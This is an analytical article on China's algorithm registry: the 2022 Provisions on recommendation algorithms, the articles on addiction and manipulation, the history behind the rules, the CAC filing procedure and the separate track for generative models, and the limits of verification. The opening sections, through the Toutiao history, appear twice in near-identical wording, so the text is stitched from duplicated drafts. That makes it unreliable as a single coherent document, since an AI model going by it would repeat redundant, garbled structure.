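# What China's algorithm registry shows about whether oversight of persuasive AI can work

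## What did China set out to control?

China has regulated recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses or ranks what each person sees online, since 1 March 2022. The rules are the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the 2022 Provisions), and the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leads their implementation. Firms must file algorithms that could sway public opinion with the CAC, which publishes lists of the filings it accepts. Firms may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, and they must let users switch off personalised recommendation. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), no country had put detailed, binding law on such common uses of AI before these rules and the later ones on synthetic media.

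To stop software from manipulating people, a regulator can make firms register it and ban the worst designs. China has tried this for longer than any other country, so it is the best place to look for evidence on whether it works. The problem has not gone away there. In November 2026, Peng (2026) was still asking what platforms owe society "beyond mere compliance" in *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?*, published in the state-run weekly Beijing Review. But any verdict depends on what the regulator was trying to achieve. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wanted to protect users from platforms, and also to protect the hold of the Chinese Communist Party and the state on public opinion.

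### What a feed optimises

A recommendation algorithm predicts something about each item it could show and puts the items with the highest predictions first. The company chooses what to predict, and watch time is a common choice.

Suppose a woman opens a video app at ten in the evening, and the software has three clips available for the top slot. The figures are invented, and real systems weigh many more signals.

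| Clip | Chance that she stays | Seconds watched if she stays | Predicted watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute recipe | 50% | 40 | 20 seconds |
| Twenty-second joke | 90% | 20 | 18 seconds |
| Three-minute soap episode that stops just before the ending | 40% | 150 | 60 seconds |

The software shows her the soap episode first. She is more likely to skip it than either of the others, but the minutes she might spend watching it outweigh that risk. If she does watch it, the software raises its estimates for similar episodes and puts more of them on the next screen. The EU's technology chief described TikTok in a similar way in November 2026, when the European Commission charged the company over "rabbit hole" effects. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the chief as saying that with each scroll or like, "the algorithm serves more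 of the same". TikTok rejected the accusations.

Nobody in the example intended to trap anyone, but the calculation includes how long the viewer watched and not whether she was glad of it afterwards. A viewer who loves the soap and one who meant to be asleep an hour ago therefore leave the same data. Companies can also raise the numbers deliberately. An employee of a Chinese news app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers began to dip, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. This is one anonymous remark, but it fairly illustrates what a retention target encourages.

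Understanding the law requires distinguishing persuasion, manipulation and addictive design. Persuasion is any influence on what people believe, choose or do, whether fair or unfair. A shop persuades you when it recommends a pan because it fits your stove, and tells you so. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting weaknesses or hiding what is being done, rather than by giving reasons. The shop manipulates you if it puts the same pan at the top of a bestseller list that it has rigged. Addictive design means product features, such as autoplay or rewards for watching, that keep people using a service longer than they intended. A video app that starts the next episode by itself can have this effect even though it may not be persuading you of anything.

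The categories overlap (autoplay can exploit tiredness, for instance), but they call for different remedies. Disclosure can counter a rigged list, since the trick depends on the buyer not knowing about it. It probably does much less against autoplay, because a viewer can understand how autoplay works and still stay up watching.

### The articles that bear on persuasion

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), from a translation project at Stanford University, gives all 35 articles of the 2022 Provisions in English. The text is not organised around any of the three words above. The Chinese verb for "manipulate", 操纵, appears only in Article 14, where its objects are user accounts, topic lists and search rankings. For influence on users' minds, the Provisions use a different verb, 诱导, which means to lead or induce.

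Article 8 is the provision closest to the watch-time problem. It requires firms to check their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results regularly, and bars them from setting up models that break the law or offend against ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". The single-sentence article does not define addiction or set a limit on hours or spending. Because it refers to "leading" users, a firm could argue that a feed which gives people more of what they already watch does not lead them to do anything. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published in March 2022, presents this clause as ethics written into law and argues that law has to rely on ethics to some extent while the technology changes so quickly. That is a reasonable excuse for vagueness, but the wording gives officials wide discretion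 and engineers no standard to measure a feed against.

Articles 6 and 11, by contrast, promote persuasion. Article 6 requires firms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a stock phrase of the Xi Jinping era for uplifting content in line with the official view. Article 11 requires them to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to actively present mainstream content on front pages, hot-search lists, topic lists and pop-up windows.

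Article 14 forbids firms to generate fake accounts, likes, comments or reshares, to block information or over-recommend it, or to rig topic lists, search results and hot searches. Users gain from this, because people take a trending list as a record of what others care about, so rigging it manipulates them. But the article also forbids acts "influencing online public opinion, or evading supervision and management". Together with Article 11, this means a company may not tilt a trending list for its own ends but must tilt it towards official values.

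The articles on users' rights are more familiar from other countries' debates. Under Article 16, firms must tell users clearly that an algorithm is recommending things to them, and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Article 17 contains the opt-out, which *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by the think tank CSIS, hailed in 2022 as a world first. Firms must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off, and they must let users choose or delete the tags used for personalisation. Because either option is enough, a firm can comply by offering a feed that ignores the user's characteristics but still ranks clips by how long people in general watch them and keeps autoplay on.

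Article 18 requires firms to develop versions of their services suited to under-18s. It bars them from pushing content to minors that could lead them into unsafe or harmful behaviour, and from using recommendation to lead them into internet addiction. The CAC evidently thinks these rules were not enough, since draft rules from September 2026 would restrict algorithms that induce minors to keep using a service, according to Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026).

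Article 12 only encourages firms to remove repeated content and break up runs of similar items, and they face no penalty for ignoring it. These measures are the text's most direct remedy for the rabbit hole in the soap-opera example. (DigiChina translates the first measure as "de-weighting", but the Chinese term, 去重, normally means removing duplicates.)

Article 24 requires a firm whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file its details and its own assessment of the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launching a service.

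The penalties are mainly in Article 31. The official Chinese text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), is more reliable here than the English version, which mistakenly lists Article 16 twice. Article 31 covers breaches of Articles 8, 14, 16, 17 and 24, among others, where no higher law already sets a punishment. Officials first issue a warning or a public criticism and order the firm to fix the problem by a deadline. They suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about 15,000 US dollars) only if it refuses or the case is grave. The fine is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so suspension is the more serious penalty, because a feed depends on new material.

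Under Article 32, officials handle breaches of Articles 6, 11 and 18 under other laws and rules. So the Provisions set no fine of their own for failing to promote mainstream values or for breaching the article on minors. But a firm that led children into addiction would also breach Article 8, which Article 31 covers. The two penalty articles don't correspond to the regulation's two aims.

### Where the rules came from

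The first aim to appear was control of content. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 its personalised stream had made it China's most popular news app. Sheehan traces the regulation back to an interview that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave to the business magazine Caijing in December 2016. Zhang said that Toutiao's algorithm simply matched people with what interested them, that the company should not instil values in anyone, and that it needed no editor-in-chief. Within days the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever, though it did not name Toutiao. In September 2017 the paper's website was more direct, publishing three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days. One warned that they shut readers in an "information cocoon",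 the Chinese policy term for a feed that narrows to what a user already likes.

In April 2018, the CAC punished ByteDance by ordering app stores to block downloads of its Toutiao app for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently closed the company's joke app. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

Sheehan grants that Toutiao had real faults, including shady medical advertisements and near-pornographic content, but he argues that its deeper offence was letting software decide what people read. Newspapers and websites had always had a person whom the Party could hold responsible for the choice of lead story. Toutiao's software chose stories according to each reader's interests, which broke the common national narrative into millions of private ones. Sheehan's reading seems right to me, since the editorial came first and the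 copyright and vulgarity complaints followed.

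## What did China set out to control?

Since 1 March 2022, China has regulated recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses or ranks what each person sees online, under the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the 2022 Provisions). The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), takes the lead in applying them. Firms whose algorithms could sway public opinion must file them with the CAC, which publishes lists of the filings it accepts. Firms may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, and they must let users opt out of personalised recommendation. China was the first country to put detailed, binding rules on such common uses of AI, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024).

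A regulator can try to stop software from manipulating people by making firms register it and banning the worst designs. China has tried this for longer than any other country, so it is the best place to look for evidence on whether it works. The problem has not gone away there. In November 2026, Peng (2026) was still asking what platforms owe society "beyond mere compliance" in *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?*, an article in the state-run weekly Beijing Review. But any verdict depends on what the regulator wanted, and the CAC wanted both to protect users from platforms and to protect the hold of the Chinese Communist Party and the state on public opinion.

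### What a feed optimises

A recommendation algorithm predicts something about each item it could show and puts the items with the highest predictions first. The company chooses what to predict, and one obvious choice is watch time.

In a simplified example, a woman opens a video app at ten in the evening, and the software has three clips it could show first. The figures are invented, and real systems weigh more signals.

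| Clip | Chance that she stays | Seconds watched if she stays | Predicted watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute recipe | 50% | 40 | 20 seconds |
| Twenty-second joke | 90% | 20 | 18 seconds |
| Three-minute soap episode that stops just before the ending | 40% | 150 | 60 seconds |

The software puts the soap episode first. She is more likely to skip it than either of the others, but the minutes she might spend on it outweigh the skips. If she watches it, the software raises its estimates for similar episodes and shows more of them on the next screen. The EU's technology chief described TikTok the same way in November 2026, when the European Commission charged the company over "rabbit hole" effects. With each scroll or like, the chief said, "the algorithm serves more of the same" (ChinaTechNews, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). TikTok rejected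 the accusations.

Nobody in the example set out to trap anyone, but the calculation includes how long she watched and not whether she was glad of it afterwards. A viewer who loves the soap and one who meant to be asleep an hour ago produce the same data. Companies can also choose content specifically to raise their numbers. An employee of a Chinese app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers began to dip, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. This is one anonymous remark, but it is a fair example of what a retention target encourages companies to do.

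Making sense of the law requires distinguishing persuasion, manipulation and addictive design. Persuasion is any influence, fair or unfair, on what people believe, choose or do. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting weaknesses or hiding what the influencer is doing, rather than by giving reasons. Addictive design means product features, such as autoplay or rewards for watching, that keep people using a service longer than they intended. A shop that recommends a pan because it fits your stove, and tells you so, is persuading you. If it puts the same pan at the top of a bestseller list it has rigged, it is manipulating you. A video app that starts the next episode automatically can keep you watching longer than you intended, though it may not be persuading you of anything.

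The categories overlap (autoplay can exploit tiredness, for instance), but they call for different remedies. Disclosure can defeat a rigged list, which depends on the buyer not knowing it is rigged. It probably does much less against autoplay, because a viewer can understand how autoplay works and still stay up late watching.

### The articles that bear on persuasion

The 2022 Provisions have 35 articles, all available in English in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) from DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University. The articles are not organised around any of the three words above. The Chinese verb for "manipulate", 操纵, appears only in Article 14, where its objects are user accounts, topic lists and search rankings. The drafters used another verb, 诱导, to lead or induce, when they had users' own behaviour in mind.

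Article 8 is the provision closest to the watch-time problem. Firms must regularly check their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results, and they may not set up models that break the law or offend against ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". The article is a single sentence that doesn't define addiction or specify a number of hours or a spending threshold. A firm could argue that a feed which gives people more of what they already watch doesn't "lead" them to addiction. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary from March 2022, presents this clause as ethics written into law and argues that law has to rely on ethics to some extent while the technology changes so quickly. That is a reasonable excuse for vagueness, but the vagueness gives officials wide discretion and leaves engineers without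 a standard to measure a feed against.

Articles 6 and 11, by contrast, call for more persuasion. Article 6 requires firms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a stock phrase of the Xi Jinping era for uplifting content in line with the official view. Article 11 requires them to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to actively present mainstream content on front pages, hot-search lists, topic lists and pop-up windows.

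Article 14 forbids firms to use algorithms to register fake accounts, to fake likes, comments and reshares, to block or over-recommend information, or to rig topic lists, search results and hot searches. This benefits users, because people take a trending list as a record of what others care about, and rigging it manipulates them. But the ban also covers acts "influencing online public opinion, or evading supervision and management". Together, Articles 11 and 14 bar a company from tilting a trending list for its own ends while requiring it to tilt the same list towards official values.

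The articles on users' rights are more familiar from debates in other countries. Article 16 requires firms to tell users clearly that an algorithm is recommending things to them, and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms in "a suitable manner". Article 17 contains the opt-out. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary published in translation by CSIS, hailed it in 2022 as a world first. Firms must let users choose or delete the tags that drive personalisation. They must also offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. Because either will do, a firm can apparently comply with a feed that ignores the user's personal characteristics but still ranks clips by how long people in general watch them and keeps autoplay on.

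Article 18 requires firms to make versions of their services suitable for under-18s. It also bars them from pushing content that could lead minors into unsafe or harmful behaviour, and from using recommendation to lead them into internet addiction. The CAC evidently does not consider the matter settled. Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026) reports that draft rules from September 2026 would restrict algorithms that induce minors to keep using a service.

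Article 12 only encourages providers to remove repeated content and break up runs of similar items, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. These measures are the text's most direct remedy for the rabbit hole in the soap-opera example. (DigiChina translates the first, 去重, as "de-weighting", but the term normally means removing duplicates.)

Under Article 24, a firm whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file its details with the CAC, along with its own assessment of the algorithm, within ten working days of launching a service.

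Article 31 sets out most of the penalties. The official Chinese text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), is more reliable here than the English version, which mistakenly lists Article 16 twice. Article 31 covers breaches of Articles 8, 14, 16, 17 and 24, among others, where no higher law already sets a punishment. Officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order the firm to fix the problem by a deadline. They suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. The maximum fine, about 15,000 US dollars, is negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Suspension is the greater threat, because a feed soon loses its use without new material.

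Under Article 32, officials handle breaches of Articles 6, 11 and 18 according to other laws and rules. The Provisions therefore set no fine of their own for failing to promote mainstream values or for breaching the article on minors. But a firm that got children addicted to its feed would presumably also breach Article 8, which does carry a fine.

### Where the rules came from

China first set out to control content, prompted by a news app. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 its personalised stream had made it China's most popular news app. Sheehan traces the trouble to an interview that the founder, Zhang Yiming, gave to the business magazine Caijing that December. Zhang said that Toutiao's algorithm simply matched people with what interested them, that the company should not instil values in anyone, and that it needed no editor-in-chief.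 On 23 December the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. In September 2017 the editors of the paper's website were more direct, publishing three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days. One warned that such software shuts readers in an "information cocoon", the Chinese policy term for a feed that narrows to what a user already likes.

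In April 2018, the CAC punished ByteDance by ordering app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently closed the company's joke app. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

Sheehan acknowledges that Toutiao had real faults, including shady medical advertisements and near-pornographic content, but he argues that its deeper offence was letting software choose what people read based on their interests. At newspapers and websites, there had always been a person whom the Party could hold responsible for featuring a story. The timing supports his argument, since the editorial on guiding opinion came out in December 2016, before the press campaign over copyright and vulgar content built up the following spring.

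The next push for regulation came from the public. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an exposé of the algorithms at Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that dominate food delivery in China. The software set delivery times so tight that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet them. The exposé went viral and state media joined the criticism. Article 20 of the Provisions now obliges firms that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the exposé prompted this rule. Courier schedules have little to do with persuasion, but the episode is good evidence that the CAC, which monitors online opinion, will write a protection into law when enough people are angry. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) describes a further step, a trial "negative list"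 from January 2026 of bad algorithm practices in delivery, ride-hailing and similar trades.

The registry itself has its roots partly in consumer protection. In 2016 a student died after receiving a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang then argued for a register of algorithms, because without one neither the public nor officials could know whether Baidu had altered its results for money. Sheehan believes this was the earliest public call for such a system. He also reports that when the CAC was consulting on the Provisions, one expert pointed to another precedent unrelated to public opinion, New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use.

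In September 2021, nine agencies, including the CAC and the Party's Central Propaganda Department, brought the two strands together in one policy document, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (translated by DigiChina, 2021). They gave themselves about three years to build an oversight system that included filing. They listed threats to "ideological security", social fairness and the rights of internet users, in that order. They wanted firms to explain their algorithms and answer complaints. They also wanted to raise the "accuracy and efficacy" of spreading positive energy, meaning they wanted targeting to work for messages they approved of. The final Provisions followed on 31 December.

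### What sets off the duty to file

Scholars of Chinese internet law tend to rank control of public opinion above user protection. Wang, in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, calls managing public opinion the fundamental rationale of China's online content rules, and says regulators have paid increasing attention to protecting users, especially minors, in recent years. Sheehan thinks the provisions on user rights and business practices were added during drafting. Neither regards the later additions as a sham, and on some points the aims coincide. For example, an information cocoon harms the person inside it and hinders a Party that wants everyone to hear the same account of events.

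The drafters, however, needed a single test for who must file, and they took it from the second aim. The test is whether a service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", a phrase from an earlier CAC regulation, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. The phrase covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives people a channel for public opinion or could incite them "to engage in specific activities". The 2018 rules also list what firms must examine in a security assessment, including staff for checking content, verification of users' real identities, activity logs, the risk of "losing control over social mobilization", and arrangements for helping the police and state security. The list does not include how much time or money users spend.

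Article 23 of the 2022 Provisions tells officials to grade algorithms by several criteria, including how much they interfere with users' behaviour. That criterion would have been a natural trigger for a register of persuasive software, but Article 24, which sets the filing requirement, leaves it out. According to the CAC's 2022 commentary, services with public opinion properties carry the extra duties of filing and self-assessment "because they involve national security risks".

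The emphasis has not faded. In December 2026, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, wrote in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* that the regulator's work now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He also repeated Xi Jinping's warning that if the Party fails the test of the internet, it will fail the test of staying in power (Zhuang, 2026).

In practice, companies have filed more kinds of algorithm than the text requires. The first batch of filings that the CAC published, in August 2022, included an app that recommends parenting tips and the algorithms that Meituan and Ele.me use to schedule their couriers. Sheehan found that many companies were unsure at first what the filing requirement covered, and some may have filed to be safe. Under the text alone, though, a shopping app with no forum, livestream or other channel for opinion must obey Article 8 but need not file,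 even if it is very good at getting people to overspend.

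## What must firms tell the regulator, and who checks it?

Few consumer apps can avoid filing in practice, even though the legal test concerns only public opinion and social mobilisation. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, advise companies to read the test broadly. In their experience, officials may apply it to any service that reaches an open audience or lets users comment, leave messages or post. On that reading, a shopping app with customer reviews probably has to file. A short-video app must file because the 2018 rules explicitly name short video.

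### One filing, step by step

The Chinese word for filing, beian (备案), means putting something on record with an authority. Under Article 24, the company behind the video app in the soap-opera example may launch its feed before filing. It then has ten working days to file information about itself, its algorithm and its product through the CAC's online system, which opened on the day the Provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer.

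A company first files information about itself, which officials must approve before it can file anything about the algorithm, according to a guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It uploads its business licence, its website or app licence, identity papers for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, proof that this person works there, and a signed letter of commitment. It also describes how it meets its "primary responsibility for algorithmic security", which under Article 7 means having the required internal rules, staff and emergency plans. Xie and Zhao consider this document and the self-assessment report the more substantial parts of a filing. This stage also gives the CAC a named contact at the company, which may be more useful to it than much of the information filed later.

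Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article, goes through the CAC's 2022 user manual field by field, and the part about the algorithm looks modest. The company enters the algorithm's type, name, version, launch date and field of use. It describes the algorithm in up to 200 characters and picks the application scenario from a menu. It answers yes or no on whether the input includes biometric data and whether it includes identity information. It also uploads its self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish, each as a file of up to 20 megabytes.

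Readers of the manual disagree about whether companies must disclose their training data. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, read it as requiring a company to name every open-source and self-built data set used to train its model, along with the source. Pekingnology read the same fields as optional, so a company could leave them all blank. If Pekingnology is right, one of the most intrusive parts of the filing was voluntary, at least in 2022. The manual has no screenshots of the pages on algorithm strategy and on risks and their prevention, which would be the pages of interest here.

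In the last part, the company links the algorithm to a product by naming the app, tracing the path a user takes to reach the algorithm, and describing each function. It must also report its number of monthly active users, the controls users have over personalisation, and its measures for protecting young people, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

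Under Article 25, officials then have 30 working days to grant the filing if the materials are complete, or refuse it with reasons if they are not. The article gives them no ground for refusing a complete filing because the algorithm is harmful. Xie and Zhao reported in 2023 that the process usually took two to three months because companies often had to correct or add to their materials. This means someone reads the filings, at least to check for gaps.

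Once officials accept the filing, the CAC issues a number, which the company must show prominently in its app with a link to the published information. One app can need several numbers. The video site Youku, for example, lists one for its search algorithm and another for its recommendation feed on its page *优酷算法推荐服务公示*.

A company has ten working days to amend its filing if the filed information changes, and twenty to cancel it if it closes the service. Recommendation software changes constantly, but a change may not affect the filed information. If the video company doubled the weight its feed gives to watch time, the 200-character description, the list of functions and the answers about personal data could all stay accurate. The self-assessment report might need rewriting, depending on how much detail the company had put into it. The regulator might therefore never learn of the change that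 matters most to the woman watching soap operas.

### What stays with the regulator

The CAC publishes the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number, along with the company's own short account of how the algorithm works. It keeps the rest:

- the sources of the data behind the algorithm, so far as the company states them
- whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information
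- the company's account of the risks and its controls against them
- monthly active users
- the controls that let users limit personalisation
- the measures for protecting young people

Anyone can check some of this by opening an app and looking for the opt-out or the version for under-18s. But to find out whether a company had considered compulsive use, an outsider would need its account of the risks, which the company gives to officials in its self-assessment report. Article 29 requires those officials to keep the commercial secrets they learn confidential.

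The CAC supplies a different template of this report for each of seven types of algorithm. Pi and colleagues compared the safeguards each template covers.

| Algorithm type | Risk mitigation | User rights | Content ecosystem | Decision evaluation | Content diversity | Model security | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
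| Search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking and selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Content filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Scheduling and dispatch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Generative AI, service to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI, technical support to firms | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

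"Content ecosystem" is the official term for keeping illegal and undesirable material out of a service and approved material prominent. Content diversity is the regulator's remedy for the information cocoon, and it applies to the three types of software that choose or order what a user sees. A company with a personalised feed must therefore account for exactly the same things as a company with a search box, even though a feed shows users material they haven't searched for. Decision evaluation sounds more like a check on outcomes than any other heading, but it applies only to dispatch software, such as the systems that schedule couriers.

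None of the seven headings is specifically about addiction, or the time or money that users spend. A question on addiction may well fall under risk mitigation or user rights, because Article 8 bans leading users into addiction and the CAC listed induced addiction among the problems behind the Provisions when it issued them. Pi and colleagues describe the focus for recommendation and ranking systems as "bias, manipulation, and user autonomy", which is close to addiction. Their comparison covers only the headings, so it doesn't show whether a company can address addiction in one sentence or must provide figures.

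The individual fields add little information. Of those that Pi and colleagues and Pekingnology describe, the only measure of use is monthly active users, which counts people but not the time they spend. A company could report 100 million users without disclosing whether they use its service for ten minutes or three hours a day.

### Two tracks

Officials handle filings differently depending on the kind of software. Since 2023 the CAC has run a separate procedure for large generative models, such as those behind chatbots, alongside the ordinary one. The regulations don't make this distinction, and Chinese lawyers coined the name "dual filing system" for it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with several lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process.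 They contradicted each other on many details but agreed that ordinary filing was relatively easy and largely a formality. Pi and colleagues, who worked mainly from official documents, likewise class the review of ordinary filings as a procedural check through the online system.

A company with a large generative model faces something quite different. The Guangzhou guide sets out the route:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and collects a form.
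2. It prepares its materials, which include rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model in-house and sets up test accounts. Some of these run with its additional moderation rules and some without, presumably so that officials can see what the model does on its own.
4. It submits the materials and the accounts to the provincial office.
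5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model and tries again.
6. The central CAC then carries out its own document review and technical evaluation. If the model passes, the company gets its number, and if not, it has to go through the filing again.

Lawyers told Bit Wise that this could mean retuning the model several times before the CAC accepted its behaviour. Pi and colleagues point out that the offline part of the procedure, which involves repeated consultations, has no explicit legal basis.

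A feed that holds people's attention goes through the ordinary procedure. That procedure doesn't require an official to open a test account, watch a few soap episodes and see what the feed recommends next. It is a lighter check than the one for large models, which is strange because Pi and colleagues describe the ordinary procedure as concerned with behaviour and social effects, and the large-model procedure as concerned with technical capability.

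One likely reason is that a chatbot can produce a sentence no moderator has seen, whereas a feed chooses among clips that moderators can screen beforehand. That makes chatbots harder to control for a regulator worried mainly about forbidden content.

A national body first set substantive criteria for assessing an algorithm's security in the February 2024 technical requirements for generative AI, according to Jia Kai's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy paper published by a Tsinghua University research centre. By then, companies had been filing recommendation algorithms for almost two years. In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued a voluntary standard on managing platforms' recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*.

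But moving feeds to the heavier track might not help the woman with the soap operas. The CAC has not officially said what it tests, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to be the main concern. A feed of lawful clips could pass such a test and still keep her up until two in the morning.

### Registration or licence?

Filing is formally a registration, since a company may launch first and file afterwards. Scholars disagree about whether it still works that way in practice. The difference matters because a licence would let the state decide which algorithms reach people at all. Bit Wise quotes both sides. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms are now "merely required to register" their security assessments with local offices of the CAC, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators began treating registration "more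 like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the models' safety and security.

Both were writing about newer AI services, and Sheehan's argument seems stronger for large generative models. The CAC gets access to the model before launch and can keep it offline. One of Bit Wise's lawyers objected that a company can't really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again. That is true, but a company could repeat this process for a long time, and a model that never gets its number has effectively been refused.

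Zhang's description fits ordinary filings better, but even there practice no longer matches the text. Pi and colleagues treat filing as a condition of market access and write that operating without a filing number is illegal. Article 24 is less strict and lets a company launch before it files. But some app stores require a number before they will list a new app, so developers who depend on those stores have to file before launch.

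It is less clear how strictly the stores apply this to an ordinary feed, because the best-documented removals concern generative AI. Xie and Zhao recount that on 31 July 2023 one leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Its notice to developers cited the rules on synthetic media and the need for a permit from the industry ministry, but did not mention algorithm filing by name.

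Chinese legal scholars also disagree about the legal nature of filing, and Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, sorts their views into four positions. Filing could be a licence in substance, because an unfiled product is not allowed to enter the market. It could be official confirmation, a kind of state recognition that other people can rely on. It could be mere notification, which officials must accept if the papers are in order. Or it could be what administrative lawyers call a factual act, in which officials gather and archive information without directly changing anyone's rights.

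Liu defends the last of these. He argues that filing isn't confirmation, because officials review the form of the materials and not their substance, and that it is more than notification, because it also serves supervision. Bit Wise's lawyers said the same about formal review. But the claim that filing has no direct effect on a company's rights is hard to reconcile with an app store that rejects apps without a filing number. Liu also says filing is not a licence, yet he wants officials to review filings strictly and give firm approval in advance, which would make it very similar to one.

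Subsidies, like the app stores, encourage firms to register. According to Pi and colleagues, Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file. In 2023, Xie and Zhao expected clients in finance, telecoms and medicine to start requiring filings from their AI suppliers. For the owner of an ordinary feed, I would call the filing number a licence to enter the market. The CAC grants it for complete paperwork, without an examination.

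### Can the CAC verify what it receives?

The law lets the CAC check what companies report. Under Article 28 it can assess an algorithm's security together with the police and other agencies, set a deadline for fixing problems, and require the company to provide technical support and data. Under Article 33 it must cancel a filing obtained with false materials or by hiding relevant facts, and in grave cases it can impose the same suspension and fine as for failing to file. It also looks at feeds during special campaigns, which are time-limited enforcement drives in which firms inspect themselves and officials then check. Companies must also submit a separate security assessment under the 2018 rules, which according to Xie and Zhao goes to the police through a different website.

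However, the filing itself gives officials little to check a firm's claims against. When the first list came out in August 2022, journalists wondered how much of their underlying software the companies had revealed in private. Sheehan and Du concluded from the manual and further reporting that the registry does not appear to give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code. An official with only the documents can look for gaps and contradictions and open the app like anyone else, but can't tell whether watch time accounts for a tenth of a clip's ranking or nine tenths.

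Officials also might not understand the code if they had it. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to make their points in a meeting with the CAC. This is weak evidence, since it is one account of one meeting, from 2022 or earlier, and engineers everywhere simplify when they brief officials. The CAC has presumably learned a good deal since then from testing chatbots. But lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests to unnamed third-party agencies, so some of the learning may have happened there.

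The number of filings is probably the bigger constraint. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. By November 2025 the registry had since grown to 5,822 entries, according to Pi and colleagues. Most of those are for generative AI, and reviewing them presumably takes up the same officials' time.

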